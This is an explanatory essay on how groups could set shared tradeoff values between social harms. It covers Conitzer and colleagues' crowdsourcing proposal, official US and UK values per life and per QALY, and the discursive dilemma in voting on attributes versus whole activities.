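# Setting shared tradeoff values for policy with voting rules, mechanism design and prediction markets

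## What a shared tradeoff value is and why it helps

A shared tradeoff value is a number that a group adopts as the exchange rate between two social harms or two social benefits. For example, a group might judge that using one gallon of gasoline is as bad as sending two bags of trash to a landfill. Governments, companies and households already make choices that imply such rates. A city that spends its environmental budget on electric buses and leaves its recycling program unfunded has given fuel use more weight than landfill waste, even if nobody on the council wrote down a rate. Another city's choices may imply the opposite, and an analyst can measure how often public bodies disagree in this way.

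Conitzer, Brill and Freeman (2015), three computer scientists at Duke University, proposed setting these rates openly and collectively. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, they sketched a system that would turn many people's judgments into exact numbers of the form "one gallon of gasoline is as bad as x bags of landfill trash". In their terms, an activity is anything whose social harm or benefit people might compare, such as using gasoline, creating trash or clearing forest. The tradeoff value is x, the number of units of one activity that people judge as bad, or as good, as one unit of the other. Two bags per gallon is the same judgment as half a gallon per bag.

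The 2015 paper suggests that shared tradeoff values could help regulators decide, for example, when an old car should be replaced with a more efficient one. Suppose the replacement saves 600 gallons over the old car's remaining life but sends the equivalent of 500 extra bags of waste to landfill. Then it is worth doing if the shared value is above 500/600, or about 0.83 bags per gallon. Firms and individuals who want to shrink their environmental footprint could also see where a given effort does the most good, a use that the follow-up paper, *Rules for Choosing Societal Tradeoffs* (Conitzer, Freeman and colleagues, 2016), stresses. The values would also help whoever sets Pigovian taxes, which are charges meant to discourage harmful behavior, because the ratio of the tax on a gallon to the tax on a bag should match the tradeoff value. The 2015 paper is a five-page research agenda that aims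 for a working, perhaps web-based, system and suggests starting with one domain, such as the environment.

With more than two activities, the tradeoff values must also be consistent, meaning that they multiply correctly. If clearing an acre of forest is as bad as using 150 gallons of gasoline, and a gallon is as bad as 2 bags of trash, then an acre must be as bad as 300 bags. In general, if t(a,b) is the number of units of b that are as bad as one unit of a, consistency requires t(a,b) × t(b,c) = t(a,c) for every three activities. If an official table instead listed an acre at 500 bags, a developer who had to make up for clearing an acre could offer a cut of 500 bags, or convert through gasoline and offer 300. Two people could then use different exchange rates from the same table, which the table was supposed to prevent. The 2016 paper requires every result to be consistent because it is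 otherwise unclear how the values should guide a choice among three activities.

### Two agents with one project each

The main argument for a shared value is that separate decisions waste effort even when everyone means well. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of two agents (an agent is any decision maker, such as a person, a firm or a government). One could do a lot about trash but cares more about gasoline, while the other could do a lot about gasoline but cares more about trash. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this wastes effort.

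Suppose two agents each have the resources for one project. Agent 1 can cut 100 bags of trash or 40 gallons of gasoline. Agent 2 can cut 40 bags or 100 gallons. Both want less of each harm, no matter who causes it, but agent 1 counts a gallon as 4 bags and agent 2 counts it as a quarter of a bag. To agent 1, 40 gallons are worth 160 bags, more than the 100 bags it could cut instead, so it cuts gasoline. To agent 2, 100 gallons are worth 25 bags, less than the 40 bags it could cut instead, so it cuts trash. Together they remove 40 gallons and 40 bags. If each had chosen its other project, they would have removed 100 gallons and 100 bags.

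The 40-and-40 result is dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better on at least one goal and worse on none. Economists call an outcome Pareto dominated if some available alternative is better for at least one person and worse for no one, judged by each person's own preferences. The 40-and-40 result is Pareto dominated too, because both agents prefer 100 and 100. The table lists all four possible outcomes and what each is worth to the two agents, measured in bags at each agent's own rate.

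| Agent 1 cuts | Agent 2 cuts | Total cut | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 | Shared values that lead to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gasoline | trash | 40 gallons, 40 bags | 200 | 50 | none |
| trash | gasoline | 100 gallons, 100 bags | 500 | 125 | between 0.4 and 2.5 |
| trash | trash | 0 gallons, 140 bags | 140 | 140 | below 0.4 |
| gasoline | gasoline | 140 gallons, 0 bags | 560 | 35 | above 2.5 |

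Now let both agents use the same value, v bags per gallon. Agent 1 compares 100 bags with 40v and chooses trash if v is below 2.5. Agent 2 compares 40 bags with 100v and chooses gasoline if v is above 0.4. For the wasteful pair of projects to come about, v would have to be above 2.5 and below 0.4 at once. So no shared value leads there, however odd the value may be. (At exactly 0.4 or 2.5 one agent is indifferent, and either choice gives an undominated outcome.)

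The same reasoning applies to any number of agents and projects. An agent who applies v picks the project with the highest total of v × gallons + bags. When the projects do not interfere with each other, these choices add up to the highest total for the whole group. No other outcome can dominate theirs, because it would need a higher total. The argument assumes that a gallon is worth the same number of bags no matter how many of each are at stake, which is reasonable for small changes but less so for large ones. For example, losing the last patch of forest in a region is presumably worse than losing the first.

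The same kind of waste occurs when each agent can cut both gallons and bags. Suppose the effort of cutting g gallons and b bags is g² + b², so each further cut is harder than the last. An agent with agent 1's priorities might cut 40 gallons and 10 bags, and one with agent 2's priorities might cut 10 gallons and 40 bags, at an effort of 1,700 each. If both had cut 25 gallons and 25 bags instead, the totals would have been the same, but the effort would have been 1,250 each, about a quarter less.

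In the one-project example, it doesn't matter whether people value a gallon at half a bag or two bags, since both rates lead to 100 and 100. Outside the range, the choice does matter. If the group adopts agent 1's own rate of 4, both agents cut gasoline and neither removes any trash. That outcome is undominated and agent 1 is very happy with it, but agent 2 gets a value of only 35, less than the 50 it gets without coordination. A rate of a quarter similarly hurts agent 1, whose value drops from 200 without coordination to 140. Agreeing on a number removes the waste, but who gains and which harm falls depend on the number, so the procedure for choosing it deserves great care.

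The table also shows that agreeing on a value may not be enough. Suppose the group settles on a value of 1 but each agent privately keeps its old priorities. If agent 2 follows the agreement and cuts gasoline, agent 1 does better by breaking it (560 against 500). If agent 2 breaks it, agent 1 still does better by breaking it too (200 against 140). Agent 2 is in the same position. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but both lose when both defect. Conitzer and colleagues write that a consensus value would "likely guide" the agents to the better outcome, and it would for people who accept the collective number as their own standard. People who don't would need another reason to keep the agreement, such as a tax, a regulation or the knowledge that others are watching.

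### What measurement can settle

Some pairs of activities can be compared without a vote. If the only harm of two activities is the carbon dioxide they emit, the tradeoff value is the ratio of their measured emissions. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Equivalencies Calculator* lists 8,887 grams of carbon dioxide for a gallon of gasoline and 10,180 for a gallon of diesel. On carbon dioxide alone, a gallon of diesel is therefore as bad as 1.15 gallons of gasoline, and someone who prefers a different number is mistaken. The ratio leaves out the fuels' other effects, such as soot.

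Comparing gasoline with trash is harder. EPA estimates that recycling a bag of trash instead of landfilling it avoids 11.8 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. A gallon of gasoline emits 8.9 kilograms, so its climate-only value is about 0.75 bags. Even this number depends on choices. Until October 2024 the estimate was 23.0 kilograms per bag, and it fell by half mainly because EPA changed its assumed average trash bag from 25 gallons to 13, as its revision history explains. With the old bag the ratio was 0.39. A planner who applied the old ratio to the new bags would undervalue gasoline by about half, and in the two-agent example would fall just below the threshold of 0.4, so nobody would cut any gasoline. The estimate also depends on how scientists convert methane, the main climate problem of landfills, to carbon dioxide. They compare the warming from the two gases over a fixed period,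 here a hundred years, and no measurement can show that this is the right period.

The effects also go beyond climate, since gasoline use makes a country dependent on foreign energy and landfills take up land. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about how much energy dependence is as bad as a given loss of land. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that such questions have objectively correct answers, and they want a collective judgment that is informed by scientific evidence but not determined by it. Much of the practical work is separating the factual questions from the value judgments, for instance by breaking each activity down into its effects.

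### Bargaining without a shared value

The two agents could also skip the common number and strike a deal in which agent 1 cuts trash on condition that agent 2 cuts gasoline. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), discusses exchanges of this sort between people with different moral views. In one example Victoria, a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, gives 1 percent of her income to fight poverty, and in return Paul, who worries about poverty, stops eating meat. Neither has changed their mind, and each thinks the deal makes the world better.

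Bargaining has one clear advantage over a shared value in that nobody has to accept a loss. As Ord points out, some undominated outcomes are worse for one party than no deal, and that party will refuse them. In the example, agent 2 would refuse 140 gallons and no bags. Of the three undominated outcomes, both agents would accept only 100 gallons and 100 bags, and they can find it without agreeing on what a gallon is worth.

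Such deals are hard to arrange. Ord says they require two kinds of trust. Factual trust is confidence that the other side is doing its part, and receipts, penalties or money held in escrow can help establish it. Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other side would have acted differently without the deal, and this is much harder to secure. If agent 2 had been planning to cut gasoline all along, it would benefit from pretending otherwise, because it would get agent 1's concession without changing its own behavior.

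Large deals are also hard to compute. *Expressive Negotiation in Settings with Externalities* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) studies negotiations in which each party's concessions affect the others, as when companies reduce pollution. It proves that finding a deal that leaves no party worse off, other than everyone doing nothing, is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. This holds even if every concession helps everybody else and each party controls just two quantities, such as gasoline and trash. When each party controls only one, such as a government's carbon dioxide emissions, the paper gives a procedure that under mild conditions converges to the largest cuts all parties can accept. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and two agents can work out their deal by hand, so trust is probably the greater obstacle in practice.

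Charity collections give some idea of the scale that bargaining has reached. *Expressive Negotiation over Donations to Charities*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, describes two donors who each value a dollar received by a charity at 75 cents. Neither will give a dollar alone, but both will sign a contract to give 50 cents each. The paper also proves that when donors may misstate how much they care, no set of rules can guarantee an efficient result, even with a single charity. Conitzer's *Making Decisions Based on the Preferences of Multiple Agents* reports on two real collections that used conditional offers, one for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami and one for victims of Hurricane Katrina. About 75 percent of donors made their gift depend on the total, so they evidently liked the option, but the two collections together raised only about $1,000. The tsunami collection, held among workshop participants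 who more or less knew one another, went better than the hurricane collection, which was open to anyone.

*Coordinating Charitable Donations* (2023) describes the same tension in charity generally: individual giving respects each donor's wishes but can be inefficient because donors don't coordinate, while a central body that pools the money may be more efficient. A shared tradeoff value is closer to the centralized approach. Millions of strangers can act on one published number without having to find partners or verify promises, but some of them will be acting on a number they think is wrong.

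### The three fields behind the proposal

Social choice is the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one collective decision, usually by voting. It provides rules for combining the submitted values, the simplest being to take the median, and tests for judging those rules.

Conitzer describes mechanism design as the search for rules that give good results even when participants lie to get their way. This matters for tradeoff values because a voter who thinks the right value is 3 bags per gallon might submit 300 to raise the average.

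In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether an event will happen. If a contract pays $1 when the event happens, a price of 43 cents serves as an estimate of a 43 percent chance. Conitzer and colleagues want to attract the people who know most about each subject, as these markets do. But no event will ever reveal the true number of bags per gallon, so the rewards would have to be based on something else.

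## Checking how far present decisions disagree

Setting a shared value is worthwhile only if present decisions imply different values, as the decisions of the two agents with one project each did. An analyst can check this by dividing each decision's cost by what it achieves and comparing the results. Suppose a transport agency requires a safety device that costs $60 million a year and prevents 10 deaths a year. The agency's implicit tradeoff value between money and lives is then $6 million per death prevented.

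The figure is only a limit. The agency would presumably have required the device at a lower price too, so the decision shows that it values preventing a death at $6 million or more. Rejecting the device would have shown a value of $6 million or less. Two agencies clearly disagree when one rejects a measure that costs less per death prevented than a measure the other accepts.

The same arithmetic works for two harms. Suppose a city pays $20 for each gallon of gasoline its electric buses save, but refuses to pay $4 for each bag of trash a recycling program would keep out of the landfill. The $20 could have kept out five bags, so the city treats a gallon as at least as bad as five bags. A second city that pays $6 a bag and refuses to pay $3 a gallon treats a gallon as no worse than half a bag. The number of bags each city treats as equal to a gallon therefore differs by a factor of at least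 ten.

To estimate the loss from such disagreement, the analyst holds total spending fixed, moves money from the measures with the highest cost per life saved to those with the lowest, and counts the extra lives saved. Suppose two agencies spend $100 million a year each. The first prevents a death for every $2 million and could spend another $50 million equally well. The second prevents a death for every $10 million. Together they prevent 60 deaths a year. Moving $50 million from the second agency to the first would raise that to 80. Alternatively, the first agency could prevent all 60 alone for $120 million, saving the public $80 million.

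This estimate is right only if the second agency actually spends its money and its program does nothing except prevent deaths. Suppose that for every death it prevents, the program also prevents illness that people would pay $8 million to avoid. Then the net cost of preventing a death is $2 million, the same as at the first agency, and moving the money gains nothing. Both conditions were a problem for the best-known estimate of this kind.

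### The estimate of 60,200 lives

*Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Graham and colleagues, 1995) collected cost estimates for 587 measures that could save lives in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 in medicine, $48,000 in injury reduction and $2.8 million in the control of toxins such as asbestos, benzene and arsenic. The median toxin measure cost almost 150 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical one. The estimates ranged from measures that saved more money than they cost to chloroform controls at paper mills, which cost $99 billion per year of life saved.

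A year later Tengs and Graham, in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, estimated how much the country was losing because of the spread. They took 185 measures with national data, 90 of them environmental, and asked experts how fully the country was already carrying out each one. For example, two cancer specialists estimated how many women over twenty had annual cervical screening. Tengs and Graham then found that the best allocation of the same money would save 60,200 more lives a year. Alternatively, the country could save as many lives as it already did for $31.1 billion a year less.

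The result became famous, partly because Graham called the lost lives "statistical murder" and cited the figure to Congress as a reason to reform regulation. In 2001 he became head of the White House office that reviews federal rules. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, checked the studies behind the estimates and found that 79 of the 90 environmental measures had never taken effect. EPA had rejected most of them or never proposed them, often because the costs looked too high. A court had struck down a group of asbestos bans, and nobody had proposed the $99 billion chloroform rule. In the example above, the second agency would have no $100 million to move. If anything, the rules that EPA turned down as too expensive are evidence that its implicit value had an upper limit.

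Tengs replied in a statement to a Senate committee that the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures, and that, according to the experts, rules EPA never issued "might nevertheless have some percent implementation". By Heinzerling's count, Tengs and Graham must then have treated at least 59 unissued rules as partly implemented, which would mean that firms had voluntarily adopted very expensive controls. Voluntary adoption on that scale is hard to believe, though some is plausible, since a manufacturer might give up asbestos for fear of lawsuits. Readers cannot check because the 1996 study did not list which measures it counted as implemented.

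Heinzerling also found that several measures appear more than once with different cost estimates. Arsenic control at glass plants, for instance, costs $2.3 million per year of life in one entry of the 1995 study and $51 million in another. If the calculation moved money from the second entry to the first, the gain came from choosing one analyst's estimate over another's. Heinzerling found too that the studies counted only deaths that someone had quantified, which for toxic substances usually means deaths from cancer. They left out other illnesses and damage to ecosystems, so the true net cost of toxin control was lower than it looked, as with the $8 million of illness in the example.

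The dispute over discounting is less one-sided. Tengs and Graham reduced future years of life by 5 percent for each year of delay, so a year gained 42 years from now counts as about an eighth of a year. This lowers the measured benefit of toxin control, because cancer tends to appear late. Tengs defended the practice with the Keeler-Cretin paradox. If future lives count in full while money earns interest, it is always better to bank the money and save more lives later, so nobody ever gets saved. Heinzerling replied that saving lives may become more expensive, and that later spending can't prevent today's exposures. Discounting is standard in government analysis, so using it is not an error the way counting unspent money is. But the discount rate and the decision to count years instead of lives are value judgments, and different choices would have changed the ranking.

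Tengs told the senators that the papers were not about EPA, and the results support this. More than half of the potential gain of 60,200 was in medicine and about 5 percent was in toxin control. Moving money around within EPA would have supplied less than 2 percent. If most of the gain comes from shifting money among medical measures, as Heinzerling reads the study, the unissued rules cannot account for most of it. They probably distort the $31.1 billion more, because scrapping an expensive rule would show up as a large saving even if nobody was paying for it. Neither total is reliable. Americans were probably leaving cheap ways to save lives unused, mostly in medicine, but the studies don't show that regulators were responsible. The 1995 medians also don't show what regulators' decisions implied, since they include so many options that regulators turned down.

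### American values for preventing a death

US agencies now state the value they place on preventing a death, usually called the value of a statistical life (VSL), so an analyst can compare the official figures directly. EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the VSL is $10 million. Economists estimate how much people would pay from surveys, the extra pay in dangerous jobs, and purchases such as smoke detectors.

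The values that agencies place on a statistical life used to differ more. In 2009 the Department of Transportation used $6.0 million and EPA nearly $7.9 million, about a third more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010). The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, after yearly adjustments for prices and real incomes. The Department of Health and Human Services started from its own review of the research and reached nearly the same value. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley 2026) gives $14.0 million for 2025 and $14.1 million for 2026. The gap between the two departments is small compared with the uncertainty in the HHS estimate,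 which ranges from $6.6 million to $21.5 million for 2026.

EPA still recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts are supposed to update to the year of the analysis. Consumer prices have risen by roughly 60 percent since 2006, so the figure is nearly $12 million today, before any adjustment for higher incomes. The White House budget office has not required all agencies to use the same figure.

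In January 2026, however, EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, announcing the change in an analysis of emission standards for combustion turbines. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026) quote the agency's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. EPA argues that its earlier estimates implied more certainty than it had, and it will report only the quantity of emissions until it trusts the models enough to value the health effects. Hubbell, who once led the EPA group that prepared such estimates, and Krupnick reply that the agency has published ranges and sensitivity tests for decades and that outside scientific panels repeatedly supported its methods. They add that EPA still reports compliance costs in dollars, though these are uncertain too. Their argument is convincing, because EPA can show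 uncertainty by giving a wide range, while omitting the dollar value in effect counts the benefit as zero, which is rarely a sensible estimate when the benefit is probably large.

When EPA tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it estimated that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. At the Transportation Department's value, preventing that many deaths is worth about $64 billion. An EPA spokeswoman said that the agency still considers health effects and that "dollars and cents don't define" their worth. Caroline Cecot, a law professor, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that leaving large benefits out of the total predictably reduces their weight against the costs that are included. An official could still give the deaths full weight in private, but outsiders would not know what rate the official had used. To work it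 out, they would first have to do the health modeling themselves, because EPA plans to report emissions, not deaths.

### British values for a year of healthy life

British officials more often value the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health or the equivalent, such as two years at half quality. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service in England on which medicines to pay for. Its standard test is a medicine's extra cost for each QALY it adds over current treatment. The accepted range was £20,000 to £30,000 until April 2026, when it rose to £25,000 to £35,000. NICE (2025) expected this change to lead it to recommend three to five more medicines or new uses a year, on top of roughly 70. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE has kept its range of £100,000 to £300,000.

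The increase was part of a trade deal that lets British medicines enter the United States free of tariffs, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reports. It did not come from new evidence about what health is worth. A health minister confirmed the link between the increase and the deal in a parliamentary answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026).

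To carry out the change, the government gave ministers the power to set the threshold NICE uses for medicines, and it dropped NICE's duty to consult on changes to its methods that follow from a minister's direction. Of the 203 people and organizations that answered a public consultation, 76 percent opposed dropping the duty, and many feared political interference. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the government answers that the threshold determines how much of the health budget goes to new treatments, which is a choice for elected politicians. NICE keeps control of its other methods. The government is right that the threshold is a value judgment. But ministers agreed on this one in a bargain over tariffs and investment, so another department that used it as the value of health would be using a number set partly to secure trade access.

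The UK Treasury values a QALY at twice the top of NICE's new standard range, even before adjusting for inflation. Its manual for judging public projects and regulations, HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* (2026), refers analysts to supplementary guidance for the value. In March 2025 a Treasury minister gave the figure as £70,000 in 2020–21 prices, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2025). The health department used the Treasury figure when it assessed a higher legal age for buying tobacco, and valued the health benefits at £417 million, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (2025) notes. At £35,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's range, the same benefits would have been worth half as much.

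The two numbers measure different things. The Treasury figure estimates what people would pay for a QALY, but a health service with a fixed budget also needs to know what it gives up when it buys a new medicine. Healthcare Economist's *Does the UK use 15000, 30000 or a 70000 per QALY* (2024) cites research by Martin and colleagues that puts the cost of gaining one more QALY in the health service at £15,000 or less. If that is right, and the money comes out of other care, a medicine that costs £35,000 per QALY displaces more than two QALYs for each one it provides. This is Tengs and Graham's reallocation argument, and it is stronger here because the health service actually spends the money.

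Economists disagree about how far to trust the £15,000 figure. Sampson and Cookson, quoted in the same article, consider such figures at best a weak guide to past performance and not enough to settle future decisions. Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, expects the higher threshold to make care more expensive without benefiting the population as a whole, and mentions a reported cost of £3 billion. At £15,000 each, that sum would buy 200,000 QALYs. The drug industry's trade body estimates that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the change (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). The net effect also depends on how many patients would go without other care if the Treasury does not cover the cost.

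The health department sometimes uses both kinds of number in one calculation. The Department of Health and Social Care's *2026 Statutory Scheme for Branded Medicines* (2026) assesses a cut in the payments that some drug companies make to the health service by converting the lost income into the QALYs it would have paid for, then multiplying them by what society would pay for each. With the figures above, a loss of £15,000 would count as a loss of £70,000. The two figures are consistent, because a QALY can be worth more than it costs. But if both are right, moving money to the health service from any program that pays close to £70,000 for a QALY would improve health.

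### Stated values and how officials use them

The table puts the official figures side by side. They are not all in the same year's prices.

| Who uses it | What it values | Official figure | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transportation department | preventing one death | $14.2 million | base year 2025 | US Department of Transportation |
| US health department | preventing one death | $14.1 million | for 2026, in 2025 dollars | Kearsley |
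| US health department | one QALY | $726,000 | for 2026, with a 3 percent discount rate | Kearsley |
| US environmental agency | preventing one death | $7.4 million | 2006 dollars, to be updated | EPA |
| NICE, most medicines | one QALY | £25,000–£35,000 | since April 2026 | NICE |
| NICE, ultra-rare diseases | one QALY | £100,000–£300,000 | unchanged in 2026 | NICE |
| UK Treasury | one QALY | £70,000 | 2020–21 prices | Parallel Parliament |

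In the United States, agencies' stated values for preventing a death are now fairly close, and most of the disagreement comes from how agencies use them. Some laws, such as the air quality standards provisions of the Clean Air Act, prohibit a formal comparison of benefits and costs, and EPA notes that the Safe Drinking Water Act is the only federal environmental statute that explicitly calls for one. Agencies that do apply a VSL use it in different ways. The Congressional Research Service looked at more than 20 rules from 2007 to 2009 and found that agencies often used the VSL to decide whether to regulate, but sometimes used it only to find the point at which benefits would equal costs, or to rule out one option. Two agencies with the same VSL can therefore make decisions that imply very different values.

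The value per QALY also depends on technical choices such as the discount rate. The $726,000 figure is the VSL divided by 19.5, the number of QALYs an average 40-year-old has left after discounting at 3 percent a year. At 7 percent, the number falls to 11.7, so the same VSL implies about $1.2 million per QALY.

In Britain the stated values themselves differ, but a change in measurement can hide or cancel a change in value. In 2026 NICE also adopted a new way of scoring quality of life, based on a new survey of the public. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, warns on behalf of the drug industry that this could restrict access to some medicines, particularly those that improve life without extending it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a medicine costs an extra £28,000 and adds 1 QALY under the old scoring but 0.8 under the new. Its cost per QALY rises from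 £28,000, near the top of the old range, to £35,000, the top of the new one, so the higher threshold has not helped it.

Some differences are justified. A health service that knows what its budget can buy has good reason to use a different figure from a ministry estimating what health is worth. There may also be a case for valuing some deaths differently. The EPA has argued that people will pay more to reduce the risk of dying from cancer than from an accident, perhaps because of the long illness and the dread. Local conditions can also justify differences. But it is hard to think of a good reason to value a death from a car crash at $14.2 million and leave a death from soot out of the calculation.

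Age is a harder case. In 2003 EPA tested a lower value per life saved for older people, $2.3 million instead of $3.7 million, in its analysis of a clean-air plan. This cut the plan's estimated benefits by more than $13 billion a year. Critics called it the "senior death discount", EPA dropped it, and Congress barred funding for analyses that used such adjustments. But the budget office still encouraged agencies to consider also presenting a value per year of life, which can have much the same effect because older people have fewer years left. People who reject the discount may not notice it in that form.

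The higher range for ultra-rare diseases is also open to dispute. NICE attributes it to the difficulty of developing medicines and gathering evidence for very small groups of patients. This explains why the medicines cost more, but it does not show that a year of healthy life is worth more to a patient with a rare disease than to anyone else. The public may still want to pay more to give these patients a chance of treatment. If so, the value should probably rise gradually with rarity. At present a medicine that costs £90,000 per QALY can fall below the ultra-rare range and far above the standard one, and many respondents to the government's consultation complained of this "cliff edge".

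## Choosing what is compared and who decides

The wording of the questions people vote on partly determines the resulting tradeoff values. In an example from the 2015 paper, three voters with fixed opinions rate a gallon of gasoline as bad as either two or three units of trash, depending on whether they judge the gallon as a whole or its effects one at a time.

### Whole activities or attributes

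Because gasoline and trash each have several unrelated effects, Conitzer and colleagues suggest breaking activities down into attributes, which are the separate effects people care about, in three steps:

1. List the attributes of each activity. Gasoline use, for example, adds to global warming and to energy dependence.
2. Determine how much one unit of each activity contributes to each attribute.
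3. Let voters set the tradeoff values between the attributes.

Simple arithmetic then gives the tradeoff values between activities. EPA's climate figures are 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide for a gallon and 11.8 for a bag. Suppose voters judge that a gallon's effect on energy dependence is as bad as another 10 kilograms, and that the land a bag takes up is as bad as another 2. The gallon scores 18.9 and the bag 13.8, so a gallon is as bad as 1.37 bags, compared with 0.75 on climate alone.

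If activity a contributes c(a,k) to attribute k, and voters give that attribute weight w(k), then the activity's score is S(a) = w(1)c(a,1) + w(2)c(a,2) + … and the tradeoff value between activities a and b is t(a,b) = S(a)/S(b). These values are always consistent, because S(a)/S(b) × S(b)/S(c) = S(a)/S(c).

Comparing attributes can also take less work than comparing activities. Twenty activities form 190 pairs, while four attributes form six. Someone still has to enter how much each activity contributes to each attribute, which takes up to 80 entries, but many of these are measurements. Conitzer and colleagues also expect voters to reason more carefully about attributes and to find some of them easier to compare, such as the carbon dioxide from gasoline and the methane from a landfill.

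Writing the list is harder. If the organizers fix it in advance, they may leave out something that matters to some voters. If voters can nominate attributes as they go, the list may become too long to manage or include the same concern twice. Voters may also want to split attributes, for instance methane into its warming effect and its risk of explosion.

The attributes should also be the effects people ultimately care about. *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice* (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018) describes an experiment on pollution controls in which participants gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness the emissions cause. Listing illness instead of emissions avoids this problem, but someone must then estimate how much illness a ton of emissions causes.

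### The discursive dilemma

In the 2015 example, everyone agrees that a gallon of gasoline adds one unit to global warming and one unit to energy dependence. The three voters disagree about how bad these effects are, measured in units of landfill trash.

| Voter | One unit of warming | One unit of energy dependence | One gallon of gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
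| Median | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The median for each attribute is 1, so a group that votes on attributes concludes that a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 2 units of trash, while a group that votes on the gallon directly concludes that it is as bad as 3. Voters 1 and 2 both think gasoline is worse than voter 3 does, but for different reasons, and each is outvoted on their own reason.

The gap can be much larger. Suppose there are three attributes and three voters, and each voter counts a different attribute as 10 units of trash and the other two as nothing. All three voters think a gallon of gasoline is as bad as 10 units of trash, but the median for every attribute is zero, so gasoline counts as harmless when they vote on attributes. Voting on attributes can also overstate the harm. If the votes on warming and energy dependence are (2,0), (0,2) and (2,2), the attribute medians add up to 4, while the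 direct median is 2.

Judgment aggregation, the study of how groups combine judgments on connected questions, grew out of a similar puzzle in law. As Mongin (2018) recounts, Kornhauser and Sager described a "doctrinal paradox" in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit extended it to any group under the name "discursive dilemma". List (2006), in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, gives the example of a three-member university committee that grants tenure only for excellence in both teaching and research. One member thinks the candidate excels only in teaching, another only in research, and the third in both. A majority finds the candidate excellent in each area, but only one member would grant tenure.

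If the committee votes on teaching and research separately and derives the tenure decision from the results (the premise-based procedure), the candidate gets tenure. If it votes only on tenure (the conclusion-based procedure), the candidate is denied. For gasoline, the attribute values are the premises and the value of a gallon is the conclusion.

No voting rule removes the problem altogether. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove that when three or more questions constrain one another, no rule can meet six modest-looking requirements at once. The requirements include accepting any consistent set of votes, always returning a consistent result, treating voters equally and deciding each question only from the votes on that question. The premise-based procedure fails the last of these because it ignores what people think of the conclusion.

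Medians do agree in one special case, when no voter who gives a higher value to warming than another voter gives a lower value to energy dependence. The same voter is then in the middle on every question. With votes of (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), for example, the attribute medians are 1 and 2, and both procedures give 3. Organizers can check for this pattern before worrying about the paradox.

Theoretical estimates suggest the conflict is common. For two yes-or-no premises and a large group, List reports that the procedures disagree in a quarter of all possible combinations of votes, or in an eighth of cases if every probability distribution over the votes is equally likely. Real opinions are not distributed in either of these ways, so neither figure predicts how often the procedures will disagree in a real committee.

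The two results differ more often when the judgments are numbers. *The Discursive Dilemma in Monetary Policy* (Claussen and Røisland, 2010) studies central bank boards that set an interest rate from estimates of the economy. In one example, six of nine members' own estimates imply a rate of at least 4.5 percent, but the medians of the estimates imply 4.0 percent. In simulations where members made independent errors in estimating two economic shocks, the two procedures gave different rates in more than two thirds of meetings.

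### Which procedure to use

List connects the choice to an older dispute about democracy. On one view, a group needs to agree only on what to do, and people should be free to keep their reasons private, which favors voting on the conclusion. On the other, a collective decision is legitimate only if the group also decides on reasons it can defend in public, which favors voting on the premises.

When a tradeoff value is built from attributes, people can see where it came from. If new research halves the estimate of a landfill's emissions, an analyst can update the value without another vote. A value from a direct vote mixes facts with priorities, so nobody can tell how much of it depends on the old estimate.

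Direct votes protect agreement among people who support a policy for different reasons. List imagines a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat, one third for scientific reasons, one third for religious reasons and one third for economic reasons. A majority rejects each reason, so the premise-based procedure leaves the habitat unprotected, a result that would be hard to defend to the legislators.

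Accuracy also matters when a question has a correct answer. Suppose each committee member has a 65 percent chance of judging each of two premises correctly, independently of the other. If both premises are true, a member has only a 42 percent chance (0.65 × 0.65) of recognizing that. A large committee that votes on the conclusion will therefore almost certainly reject it, while one that votes on the premises will almost certainly get it right. List also describes the reverse case, in which experts may be able to tell that a space shuttle has a fault but not which part is faulty. If they vote on each part separately, no part gets a majority against it, and they declare the shuttle safe.

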